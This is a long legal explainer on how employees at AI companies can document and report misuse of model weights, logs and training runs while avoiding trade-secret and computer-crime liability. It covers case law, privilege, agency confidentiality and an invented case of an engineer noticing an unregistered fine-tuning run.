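Employers argue that these tests reward employees for rummaging through company files. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia ruled that employees may not "pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents" just because the papers might help to expose a violation. The judge reasoned that otherwise anyone could take documents and think of a whistleblowing reason later. Employers also object that they cannot tell in advance when they may enforce their own rules. Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010) calls the *Quinlan* test "murky".

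Erhart's spreadsheet contained customers' social security numbers, and Vannoy's contained employees'. Each man moved the numbers to a private email account without asking these people, who had done nothing wrong and had no part in the dispute. A hacker who got into either account could have harmed them.

One argument for letting employees copy documents is that evidence can disappear. Judge Bashant cited the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which shredded two tons of documents just before the SEC investigated its client Enron. She also quoted legal scholars who said that the SEC received over 3,200 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2013, and that documents help it decide which tips deserve attention. Erhart said his bank had told its auditors not to put suspected violations in writing. If that was true, investigators who had only a precise description of the records might have found nothing.

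*Cafasso* answers much of the Virginia judge's objection, because an exception limited to reasonably necessary documents does not protect an employee who takes documents indiscriminately. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the vagueness hurts employees more, since they have to decide what to copy years before a court rules on whether they were right. The Employer Handbook's *Can employees use your confidential documents to prove discrimination?* also points out that a New Jersey employer can improve its position by safeguarding confidential documents.

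The objection about third parties is harder to answer. A whistleblower can rarely justify taking thousands of strangers' identity numbers to prove misconduct by a few executives, and the courts were generous to Erhart and Vannoy on this point. AI companies hold many private user conversations, so an employee who copies a whole database to prove one misuse could do far more damage than either of them.

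### What binds the courts in California

*Quinlan* and *Niswander* don't bind California courts, though judges there may find them persuasive. *Vannoy* guides the Labor Department judges who hear Sarbanes-Oxley complaints from any state. But an employee can move such a complaint to federal court if the department takes too long, and the board's rulings don't bind federal judges.

Federal courts in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's published decisions. *O'Day* therefore binds them in age discrimination cases and will influence other retaliation claims. *Cafasso* binds them less than its frequent quotation suggests, because the Ninth Circuit expressly left the public policy exception undecided. Judge Bashant's 2017 ruling adopted the exception, but other judges need not follow it because it is a trial court's decision.

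Trial courts have disagreed about whether to enforce confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers. Federal judges in California refused to do so in *Ruhe v. Masimo* (2012) and *Siebert v. Gene Security Network* (2013), both involving alleged fraud on the government. In *Ruhe*, the whistleblowers had taken only relevant documents. The Virginia judge in *JDS Uniphase* applied California contract law and enforced the agreement.

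State trial courts must follow the published *Garrabrants* opinion on theft and on section 502. But the opinion's statement about fear that evidence would be destroyed was guidance for a possible retrial and concerned a privacy claim. A company suing for breach of contract could therefore argue that an employee still needs such a fear to justify copying, as Erhart needed it to justify the email to his mother.

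California's Supreme Court has not decided whether, or how far, public policy excuses a whistleblower's copying, or whether an employee may keep a copy once the government has one. Erhart kept files in his email account until 2021 because he thought deleting them would destroy evidence. The Court of Appeal considered this relevant to whether he had meant to steal them, but did not say he was entitled to keep them.

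How much an employee may copy is even less certain when the danger being reported is catastrophic but lawful, because the copying cases all involve suspected illegality. A covered employee under SB 53 could argue that section 1107.1 of the Labor Code shows a public policy in favour of warning the Attorney General, and that a credible warning requires some documents. The argument is reasonable, but a judge who accepted it would still have to decide what "reasonably necessary" means when the employee has no violation to prove.

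## Documenting misuse of weights, logs and training runs

In the copying cases, the employees who did best had mostly taken only relevant documents. An employee who sees someone misuse an AI model can often report it without taking any. The company's systems usually record who opened a file and who started a training run, so the evidence exists even if the employee has no copy. Officials mainly need someone to tell them that it exists, what it shows and where to find it.

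### Evidence by type

The table assumes an engineer at a large AI developer. Companies differ in what they let staff see.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Sensitivity | What an employee may normally see | Least intrusive record | What crosses a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which model someone moved or used | Highest, since a copy can run | File names and locations; few staff can open the files | File name, location, date, and any fingerprint a log already shows | Copying any part of them |
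| Access logs | That an account opened or moved a file at a certain time | Low for a single entry; high for a whole log | Logs of the systems they work on | Account, action, time and name of the log | Looking up a person without a work reason; exporting the log |
| Training-run records | That a run took place, and on which model and data | Low for the name and time; high for the settings | Runs on clusters they share | Run name, start time, account, number of chips | Copying settings, code or training data |
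| Evaluation results | What the company knew about a danger, and when | Low for a pass or fail; high for methods and transcripts | Tests they run or review | Name and date of the test, result, title of the report | Keeping dangerous transcripts; running a restricted test |
| Chat messages | Who gave an order, and why | Usually business information; sometimes legal advice | Channels they belong to | Date, channel, participants, and the key words | Joining a private channel on a pretext |
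| Personal or user data | Whom the misuse affected | High, and other people have rights in it | Only what a task requires | Number of people, type of data, dates, location | Exporting conversations or lists of names |

An access log identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. An assistant may log in for an executive, or an intruder may have the password. Building entry records could help show who used the account, but an investigator, rather than the employee, should collect them. Otherwise, logs are strong evidence. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, a law firm's advice to companies, points out that logs are hard to fabricate and avoid disputes over witness credibility. The advice is about logs of employees' activity, but the same is true of logs of an executive's activity.

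An unrecorded training run is harder to prove, because part of the evidence is a missing entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that a developer's declared computing follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared computing. It lists whistleblower programmes among six ways to do both, and describes them as relatively ready to use. The paper deals with thousands of chips running for months. Two thousand chips running for 60 days use 2.88 million chip-hours. A fine-tuning run, which gives an existing model some extra training to change its behaviour, might use 64 chips for nine hours, or 576 chip-hours, which is one five-thousandth as much. Power meters would probably miss a run that small, so the only warning may come from someone who saw the log.

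A missing entry also proves little if the company's register of runs is unreliable. If one in ten ordinary runs is never recorded, an executive's run may be missing because of an oversight. An employee who uses the register every day can say how often runs are left out.

Evaluation results matter most when they contradict something the company told the public or a regulator. In that case, the name and date of the test may be enough to start an inquiry. Nobody should keep a transcript at home in which a model explains how to make a weapon, because the transcript itself is dangerous.

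Chat messages can include advice from the company's lawyers, which is usually privileged, meaning the company can keep it out of court. Tech Worker Handbook's *Note Taking and Record Keeping* quotes whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman's warning that handing over privileged documents may force the employee's own lawyers, or the government's, to withdraw from the case. Communications that further a crime lose the privilege, but a judge decides whether that exception applies. Employees should tell their own lawyer that possibly privileged messages exist before describing their contents.

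Employees should be most careful about copying user data, because doing so harms people who did nothing wrong. Some of it is also illegal to possess. In a 2025 case that AIWI summarises, more than 30 current and former xAI annotation workers reported that the company's Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Knowingly possessing such images is a federal crime with only a narrow defence, so an employee should never save one as proof. An employee can instead record the time and the system's reference number, which are enough for the authorities to find the image.

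Companies' internal AI assistants create a newer problem. Quinn Emanuel warns that an assistant with overly broad permissions can draw on files an employee would never have found by hand. An engineer who asks the assistant what an executive has been training may receive material from a restricted folder, and the question stays in the assistant's log. The firm also tells companies that questions outside an employee's role can help prove willful theft.

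### Why an employee almost never needs the weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. That is roughly 180 times the eleven gigabytes that Mary Cafasso copied, which the Ninth Circuit called "vast and indiscriminate".

A 32-byte fingerprint can identify the same file. SHA-256, a standard method for making one, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same number, but changing a single parameter produces a completely different one. SHA-256 is designed to make it practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint. The weights in this example are 62.5 billion times larger than their fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct them from it.

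Suppose a log shows the fingerprint of a file that an executive sent to an outside server, and the company's records list the same fingerprint for its unreleased model. An investigator can then show that the two files are identical without the employee having to handle either. Federal courts already accept this kind of proof under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a qualified person certify a digital copy as genuine by a process of digital identification, usually by comparing fingerprints. Even the first eight characters of a fingerprint are useful, since they allow about 4.3 billion combinations, far more than the number of model files a company is likely to have.

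But a fingerprint doesn't show who copied a file, when, whether they had permission, or what the model does. It is useless without a second fingerprint to compare it with, and the two won't match if someone has fine-tuned the model slightly, stored it at a different precision or split it into different files, even though the stolen model may work just as well. A fingerprint in an employee's notebook proves only that the employee wrote it down, so the official still needs the company's log.

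Making a fingerprint of a weights file requires reading the whole file, so an employee whose job doesn't include opening the weights should note only a fingerprint that a log or register already displays. A fingerprint is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret because a competitor couldn't use it, but a broad confidentiality agreement may still cover it.

Weights are hardest to replace as evidence when the misuse is built into the model. If an executive has secretly trained a model to obey one person, officials may need to run it to prove that, and the executive could delete the only copy. An employee's private copy would be of limited use, because the defence would suggest that the employee had altered it, and the best rebuttal would be a matching fingerprint in the company's records. The copy could also do enormous harm if anyone stole it. None of the courts in the copying cases excused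 anything comparable. The employee should tell a lawyer at once where the model is and why it may disappear. Sometimes that will be too late to save the model, but the law does not reliably protect someone who copies the weights to preserve them.

The authorities can also act before they know why someone copied a file. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes the case of Xuechen Li, whom xAI accuses of uploading its entire source code to a personal account. Li says FBI agents searched his home, car, hotel room and person the day before xAI sued him, and took phones, computers and a flash drive. A judge then ordered him to hand over devices and accounts and to identify every place where xAI's information might be. Li had to choose between answering questions, which could help prosecutors, and staying silent, which could hurt him in the civil case. He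 invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself in response to many of xAI's questions. Nothing suggests he was a whistleblower, but an employee who copied the same material to report wrongdoing could face the same choice.

### Notes, witnesses and a description of the records

The usual alternative to copying is to write a dated note from memory soon after the event. The note should cover what happened, when, who was there and why the employee was in a position to see it. The Tech Worker Handbook's template adds which law or policy the conduct might break and what other evidence exists. The handbook also quotes advice to leave out speculation, opinions and any animosity toward colleagues.

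The note should include the run names, times and account names that the employee came across in ordinary work, because an investigator can search for them. It should also list the witnesses and what each one saw. The employee should not question colleagues to find out more, since that may alert the people involved and make the witnesses' later accounts look rehearsed.

A description of where records are kept can be more useful than a copy of one. It might name the log, the team that runs the system and how long the company keeps entries. Officials can then demand the original or order the company to preserve it. A company employee can certify the original as a regular business record, which makes it easier to use in court than a photograph of a screen. Tech Worker Handbook's *Documenting Evidence* quotes a whistleblower lawyer's advice to compile a detailed list of material to subpoena while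 still working at the company. The handbook also repeats tips on hiding files and avoiding detection. An employee should ignore these, because following them can look like theft and lead to the loss of legal protection.

The SEC's process for tips fits this approach well. A tip must name at least one subject and describe the alleged wrongdoing, but supporting documents are optional. On *Form TCR*, which people use to submit tips, they must describe the evidence they have and the location of evidence they don't have. They must also explain how they obtained their information, and whistleblowers who want an award must sign the form under penalty of perjury. A note that separates what the employee saw from what they inferred makes it much easier to answer truthfully.

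Notes are weaker evidence than logs. A company can argue that the employee misread a time or made up an entry, and a court will not usually accept a note as proof of what it describes. But under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness who has forgotten the details can use a note to refresh their memory. If that fails, the note may be read aloud in court, provided the witness wrote it while the event was fresh in their mind and it accurately reflects what they knew. The other side can usually inspect a note that a witness uses this way, which is another reason to leave out insults.

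It also matters where an employee writes the notes. According to a *Wired* report that Tech Worker Handbook quotes, Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a script to retrieve notes from her corporate email account. The notes documented incidents she considered discriminatory. The script set off a security system, and Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her the next month. Google accused her of taking confidential, business-sensitive documents, among other violations. If she had written the notes on her own paper, she would not have needed to retrieve them from the company's system.

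### The risk in notes that contain secrets

Information can remain a trade secret even when someone writes it down from memory. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), Ohio's Supreme Court held that a client list could be a trade secret even though a former employee had memorised it. The federal theft statute covers sketching and drawing a secret as well as copying it, although the prosecutor must still prove both required intents. An engineer who goes home and writes down a training run's settings from memory has therefore recorded the secret, even without taking a file.

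The risk is still much lower than with copies. An engineer who reads a log for work and remembers it hasn't accessed a computer improperly. California law also doesn't treat merely possessing a trade secret as misappropriation, as Beck Reed Riden explains. But the employee's contract may cover the name of a project or require the return of notes about company business.

The simplest precaution is to leave out whatever a competitor could use. An investigator learns as much from "The record lists the training settings" as from the settings themselves. An employee who thinks a technical detail is essential can explain it to a lawyer in person, under the federal immunity.

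Notes may not stay private either. The FBI agents who searched Li's property also took notepads and notebooks. Inman says that notes an employee makes at a lawyer's direction are "arguably protected", but those made in the ordinary course of the job probably are not. An employee should therefore consult a lawyer early and, until then, write every note on the assumption that the company will read it. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* advises people to keep a copy of everything they submit, which is easy with one's own notes. If the submission contains company documents, counsel can keep the copy.

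### What the 30-case study shows about evidence

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Beri and Baker researched 58 questions about each case, but the paper gives no figures on what evidence the whistleblowers brought, so it can't show whether those with documents did better than those without.

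Its closest measure is what people knew. At least 90 percent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, though not necessarily details such as the exact sum in a fraud. At least 90 percent were also insiders, and about four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. An engineer who has seen one odd log entry knows much less than most of these people did, enough to consult a lawyer but perhaps too little to accuse anyone.

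The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80 percent of the cases. Where the end date was known, the median length was about three years. If AI misuse follows the same pattern, the company will often keep producing new records, which officials who know where to look can get even if the first log entry is gone. This weakens the case for copying records in a hurry, except when the misuse happens only once.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported outside it. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Employees should therefore also note the date of each report they make and of anything their managers do to them afterwards, since a retaliation claim may depend on these dates.

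Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is seriously biased. It includes only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in reporting, so it omits people whose evidence was too weak for anyone to take seriously.

AIWI's six named cases from AI and technology companies have the same bias, but they show people succeeding with different kinds of evidence. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents, and AIWI credits her testimony with shaping laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Shane Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate about violent and sexualised pictures from Microsoft's image generator, and Microsoft later changed some of its safety features. Officials could check much of his complaint by using the product. Misuse of an internal model is harder to check from outside, so an employee who reports it will depend more on company records.

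Documents can also identify the person who disclosed them. AIWI describes a February 2026 case in which OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT to compare news stories containing leaked information with internal messages and documents, to find out which employees had seen that information. On the SEC's form, people must flag any document that could reveal who they are.

### Destroying or altering evidence

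Section 1519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years, twice the maximum for ordinary trade secret theft.

A person can be guilty of obstruction before an investigation starts. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, it is enough that the person had a possible investigation in mind. Obstruction must be a substantial purpose but need not be the only or main one, and the person need not know that the matter falls under federal authority. Prosecutors must prove that the record was actually destroyed, altered, concealed or falsified. In *United States v. Katakis* (2015), the court upheld an acquittal because prosecutors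 couldn't prove that a man had succeeded in deleting his emails, and moving them to a "deleted items" folder was not concealment.

Under Section 1519, if an executive wipes a training log because federal investigators might ask for it, the wiping is itself a suspected violation of law. An employee may report it in confidence under the federal immunity, even if it is unclear whether the original run was illegal. A system that routinely erases every log after 30 days violates nothing unless someone uses the schedule to get rid of evidence. Section 1519 covers only matters within federal authority, so it may not apply to records that only California's Attorney General wants. California has a separate law against destroying evidence that someone knows is about to be produced in an investigation.

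The employee has to obey the same rules. Someone who copies too much, panics and deletes the files, or who deletes messages that make them look bad, may turn a contract dispute into a criminal case. A note written in May and dated March is a false entry if the employee means to influence an investigation with it. An employee should also not move or rename company records to protect them, because that can look like concealment. If a file shouldn't be where it is, the employee should leave it there, stop opening it and ask a lawyer what to do.

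### An invented case, from first suspicion to a file for counsel

In this fictional case, an engineer in California keeps the job queue running on a large AI developer's computing cluster. On the afternoon of Tuesday, March 9, she reads the cluster's log to find out why the overnight jobs were late. She sees that the chief product officer's account started a fine-tuning run called heron-ft-07 at 2:14 that morning, using the company's unreleased model. She checks the register of runs, which she uses every day, and finds no entry for it.

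She has done nothing wrong so far. Her job includes reading both the log and the register, and under *Van Buren* her suspicion does not make the access illegal. The likely mistake now is to look for more by opening the executive's folders or asking the company's AI assistant what else he has trained. Instead, she finishes her repair and closes the log.

Next she considers innocent explanations. The run might be an urgent fix for a customer or an authorised security test, and an assistant may have been using the account. Her job includes reporting unregistered runs that delay the queue, so she could report this one in the usual way, but the report might reach the executive. If she asks about the run, she must give the true reason. Inventing a billing problem to get a colleague to open the run's files would be an improper means of obtaining them. She decides to wait until she has talked to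 a lawyer.

That evening she writes a note by hand:

> I am writing this at home on Tuesday, March 9, at 7:40 p.m. At about 2 p.m. today, I was reading the cluster log to fix the late queue (ticket 5518). I saw that the chief product officer's account had started a fine-tuning run, heron-ft-07, at 2:14 a.m. Pacific. The run used 64 chips for about nine hours, and its base model was the unreleased one. The run register had no entry for it. Tom Brandt was helping with the repair and also saw the log. I do not know who was using the account or what the run was for.

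The ticket number shows that she had a work reason to read the log. The last sentence limits her claim to what she knows. She left out the training settings, which a competitor could use and an investigator can find from the run's name. The log itself would have been better proof, but emailing it to herself would probably have broken her contract and might have violated section 502 of the California Penal Code.

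On Wednesday she looks for a law that the run may have broken. The company's safety framework is public, and in it the company promises to register and assess every fine-tuning run on an unreleased model. SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so she now suspects that the run broke the law as well as an internal rule. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises these duties for staff at AI companies, and she can read that at home too. Discussing the matter with a chatbot on her work account would be a mistake. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports that the hospitality company Dorsia has sued a former engineer, alleging that he planned his move to a rival on a company-paid Claude account and ignored its warnings.

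On March 17, again during her ordinary work, she sees a second run from the same account, heron-ft-08, again finds no entry, and writes another note. She knows from her job that the log erases entries after 30 days, so the first run's log entry will disappear around April 8.

Copying is most tempting in a case like this, and the argument for it is fairly good, because she is allowed to read the log and the entry is relevant, brief and soon to be deleted. A court applying the "reasonably necessary" test might well excuse a copy of that one entry, but would be much less likely to excuse a copy of the whole month's log, which contains the work of hundreds of colleagues. Copying even the single entry carries some risk under section 502, so she should use the three weeks she has left to consult a lawyer, who can weigh the risk and may be able to get the entry preserved without her copying it.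 She also shouldn't switch off the automatic deletion unless that decision is part of her job, because section 502 also covers altering data without permission.

She calls a whistleblower lawyer from her own phone and mentions the April 8 deadline first. By the time they meet, her file contains:

- her two original notes and a one-page timeline;
- a list of the records to demand, with the name of each system, the team that runs it and the date when entries disappear;
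- Brandt's name and what he saw;
- the public safety framework, with the relevant promise marked;
- her own copies of her employment and confidentiality agreements;
- a list of innocent explanations and of what she doesn't know.

The file contains no weights, logs or messages from the company. Before the meeting she notices that her first note gives the run's length as nine hours, but she now thinks it was closer to eight. She keeps the original as it is and adds the correction on a separate page with that day's date, rather than making the likely mistake of writing a cleaner version and throwing the original away.

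## Handing the evidence over and answering the employer

The engineer in the invented case goes to a lawyer before an official, and most whistleblowers should do the same. The federal immunity covers disclosures to either, so starting with the lawyer doesn't reduce her protection under trade secret law. The lawyer can tell her which law the training runs may have broken and remove material that could hurt her or the case. This review matters because an official can't advise her and may have to act on whatever she hands over, including a page she should never have had. The lawyer can also report without naming her. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous tipster who wants an award needs a lawyer.

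The lawyer can also choose an agency with the power to act. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

### What attorney-client privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep certain communications out of court. The communications must be between a client and an attorney, intended to be confidential and actually kept so, and made to get or give legal advice. The privilege covers a first consultation even if the lawyer declines the case. It doesn't cover a request for help in committing a crime. An employee can safely ask whether copying a log would be legal, but not how to get into a locked folder.

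Attorney-client privilege protects the engineer's conversation with her lawyer, but not the facts or documents she brings to it. The company can ask her under oath what she saw in the log, though not what she told her lawyer. If she had copied the log and given it to the lawyer, the copy would still be an ordinary company document, and a court could order the lawyer to produce it.

The company's lawyers are the wrong people to ask for personal advice. They count as attorneys under the immunity, but their client is the company, so the company controls the privilege and can use what the employee tells them.

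The employee can also lose the privilege by sharing privileged documents with the government. In the Ninth Circuit, a person who voluntarily gives an agency such a document generally can't withhold it from anyone else later. Counsel should therefore send the agency a factual account and the supporting records, but not the legal analysis or the client's emails.

### Screening the file, and *Wadler v. Bio-Rad*

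A careful lawyer then sorts the material, recording when and how each item arrived, keeping an untouched copy and setting aside anything irrelevant. The lawyer also looks for the company's own privileged documents, ideally with help from a colleague who won't work on the case. An employee whose lawyer mishandles these documents can lose that lawyer just when the company sues. In *Clark v. Superior Court* (2011), a California appeals court left in place an order removing a former VeriSign executive's lawyers because they had read too much of the privileged material he had kept.

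A whistleblower can sometimes use the company's privileged documents in a lawsuit. The leading example is *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc. et al* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Sanford Wadler, Bio-Rad's general counsel for nearly 25 years, told the board's audit committee in February 2013 that he suspected bribery in the company's Chinese business. Bio-Rad fired him in June, and he sued for retaliation. Just before trial, the company asked the court to exclude any testimony based on what he had learned as its lawyer, which would have removed almost all of his evidence.

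Judge Joseph Spero refused, holding that federal law let Wadler use privileged material if he reasonably believed it was necessary to prove his case, and that the court could protect sensitive documents. Bio-Rad had also weakened its position. It had waived privilege over its outside lawyers' 41-page presentation on Wadler's concerns by giving it to the SEC and the Justice Department. It had also publicly filed an earlier complaint of Wadler's that Bio-Rad itself said disclosed privileged communications.

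The jury's verdict led to an award of about $11 million. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld about $8 million for the violation of California public policy and vacated about $2.96 million awarded under the Dodd-Frank Act, according to Willkie (2019). Orrick explains that Wadler lost the Dodd-Frank money because he had reported only inside the company. The court also rejected Bio-Rad's objections to the evidence.

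An engineer can't rely on *Wadler* as much as a lawyer can. Judge Spero applied a professional rule that lets lawyers reveal a client's confidences in a dispute with that client, and the case was a retaliation suit, not a first report to an agency. If an engineer's file contains a memo from the company's lawyers, the engineer's own lawyer should set it aside unread and build the report from other records.

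California requires lawyers, including in-house lawyers at AI companies, to keep a client's secrets "at every peril", with an exception for preventing a criminal act likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. The exception doesn't cover a catastrophic danger that involves no crime. Judge Spero avoided the state rule because Wadler's federal and state claims overlapped. But a lawyer who sues only under California law must be able to prove the claim without breaching the privilege.

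### Why asking a chatbot is not asking a lawyer

An employee who is afraid to call a lawyer may ask an AI chatbot first. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that a defendant's chats with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were not privileged. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out possible defenses after learning he was the target of an investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording the chats when they searched his home, and the judge let prosecutors read them.

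Judge Rakoff's main reason was that Claude is not an attorney. He added that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. Heppner also hadn't sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Sending the results to his lawyers later did not make them privileged. He also waived any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude.

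The judge's point about confidentiality is his weakest, since email providers reserve similar rights and courts still treat emails to a lawyer as privileged. But his first reason is enough to decide the case. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs it with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where the court protected material that someone had prepared with AI for litigation. Judge Rakoff also suggested that the result might differ if a lawyer told the client to use the chatbot, which might then count as the lawyer's agent.

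AI Law Wiki suggests that courts may treat business accounts with stronger confidentiality terms differently. That won't help most employees, because the business account usually belongs to the employer. According to Law360, the hospitality company Dorsia is using chats from such an account in its suit against a former engineer, and alleges that Claude warned him he would be "toast" if he took its confidential information to a rival called Rumor. Although he was not a whistleblower, an honest employee who asks a work account about keeping a log leaves the same kind of record. The company can use any warning in the reply to argue that the employee knew the copying was wrong.

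Pasting the log into a chatbot is worse. National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that entering a trade secret into a public AI tool may count as disclosing it to an outside party. The immunity wouldn't cover that disclosure, because the chatbot's provider is neither an official nor an attorney. If the employee's own company provides the chatbot, the employee is sending the question to the employer.

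### Sending material to an official in confidence

Once the lawyer has chosen an agency, the safest first step is to contact it without sending any secrets and ask who should receive them and how. The lawyer then puts the account of events in one document and the technical details in a separate appendix, so that officials can share the account without exposing the secrets. Each page of the appendix should be marked confidential. The lawyer sends everything through the agency's secure channel and keeps the confirmation with an exact list of what was sent.

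The cover letter should match the terms of the immunity. For a report to California's Attorney General, it might read:

> This report is for your whistleblower staff. Appendix A contains trade secrets. My client discloses them to you in confidence under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), solely to report a suspected violation of SB 53. Please withhold Appendix A from any public records request, and contact me before sharing it outside your office.

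The letter should state only the employee's actual purposes. If the employee also wants to use the files in a pay dispute, counsel needs to deal with that before sending anything.

To request confidential treatment from the SEC under its general rule, a person must put a set legend on every page and send a separate request to the office that handles freedom-of-information matters. But marking a document doesn't guarantee that it stays secret. Skadden's *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (2018) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can decide to release marked material and give the submitter only five working days to object, so an employee's lawyer who receives such a notice has to respond quickly.

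### What binds the official

The *Trade Secrets Act* (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets that they learn through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. Authorized disclosures can include sharing the material with another agency. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must lose their jobs. The section doesn't bind state officials.

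The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Ropes & Gray's *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025) notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., defines a trade secret differently under FOIA than many state laws do. The court's definition is narrower, so an agency that withholds a run log may have to classify it as confidential commercial information instead.

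In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier for information to qualify for FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information. Information can now qualify if the owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, without proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary, so counsel has good reason to ask for one in writing. Since 2016, an agency withholding information must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects.

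*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) criticizes the 2019 decision for making it easier for companies to hide damaging information, and welcomes two later appeals court rulings that read the exemption more narrowly. The criticism is fair from the public's point of view, but a whistleblower benefits from a broad exemption because it supports the claim that the disclosure was "in confidence". Other FOIA exemptions cover some law enforcement records, including those that could identify a confidential source.

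Giving trade secrets to Congress requires more caution. FOIA doesn't apply to Congress, and the Constitution protects members from liability for what they reveal in a hearing. Counsel should agree on terms with committee staff before sending a trade secret.

California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from disclosure under public records law, but this doesn't stop the Attorney General from sharing them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Employees outside the safety roles don't get this exemption, so they depend on the general exceptions for investigations and official information.

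SB 53 also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the text on Counsel Stack, these reports are also exempt from public records requests. This gives employees outside the safety roles a confidential way to report an incident. But section 1107.1 doesn't list the office as a protected recipient, so protection from retaliation would have to come from section 1102.5 or another law. When the lawyers Gray and Noveroske described the act, the office had not yet released its official reporting system and offered only interim contact details. An employee should ask how the office will protect a technical appendix before sending one.

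### Filing under seal

A retaliation lawsuit is usually public, so counsel has to separate the secrets from the rest of the complaint. In *Wadler*, Wadler's counsel sent Bio-Rad the draft complaint and asked if it had any objections. Bio-Rad objected only to one exhibit, the presentation by its outside lawyers, so Wadler filed that exhibit under seal and the rest publicly. This method avoids arguments later, but it works only when the company already knows about the dispute. It would ruin a whistleblower suit under the False Claims Act, which must stay hidden from the company while the government investigates.

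Without the company's agreement, counsel files a redacted version publicly and asks the judge to seal the full one. The public version must not describe the secret in other words. If the judge refuses to seal a document, the employee can usually withdraw it or file it without the secret. If the judge seals a document and later unseals it, the employee should still have immunity, because immunity under the statute depends on how the employee filed the document.

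A judge shouldn't unseal documents just because the employee needs them to prove the case. In *Siedle v. Putnam Investments* (1998), a federal appeals court faulted a trial judge for unsealing documents without first considering the company's claim of privilege. Keeping them sealed would not have weakened the employee's complaint.

### If the agency leaks the secret

An agency can make a serious mistake with a company's secrets, as the FDA did in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 2005). The FDA approved the company's thyroid drug in August 2000 and the next day posted its manufacturing secrets online, where they stayed for five months. The company sued for more than $1.3 billion, and the court allowed it to pursue claims against the government for misappropriation and breach of confidence.

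A company may also have a constitutional claim if an agency discloses its trade secrets. In a case brought by the drug maker Vanda, a federal claims court held that such a disclosure could amount to taking property without compensation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Does Government Disclosure of a Company's Trade Secrets Amount to an Unlawful Taking Under the Fifth Amendment?*.

If a careless official lets the file leak, the company's claim is against the government. The immunity covers the employee's own confidential disclosure, and nothing in the statute removes it after such a leak. The company may still suspect the employee of leaking the file. The employee's best defense is a record of exactly what counsel sent, when and to whom, especially if the leaked version contains pages that were never in the submission.

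### How the employer may respond

An employee who has taken files should expect some of these responses:

| Employer's response | Employee's answer | Cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for return | Counsel returns company devices and originals, and holds any copies unused | Legal fees; confirms that the employee took files | The company can use the reply as evidence |
| Emergency court order | Agree to freeze the files, except for confidential use by counsel and the government | Temporary loss of control over the files | The judge may refuse the exception |
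| Forensic inspection | Offer a neutral examiner and a narrow search | Examiner's fees; lost privacy | The search may find files the employee forgot |
| Breach and conversion claims | Argue that public policy or the contract itself allowed the copying | Possibly years of litigation | The employee must justify the files they took |
| Dismissal for taking files | Sue for retaliation and challenge the company's reason | Lost pay while the case continues | The copying may be a lawful reason for dismissal |

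An employer's demand for the return of its files often gives the employee only a few days and may require them to delete everything. They should not delete anything, because a person who expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. The employee's lawyer can suggest that an outside specialist preserve one copy and then remove the files from the employee's devices. The reply should be short and accurate because it can affect the case. A letter from Michael Pircio's lawyer helped Pircio win, but one from Timothy Loftus's lawyer raised doubts about Loftus's purpose.

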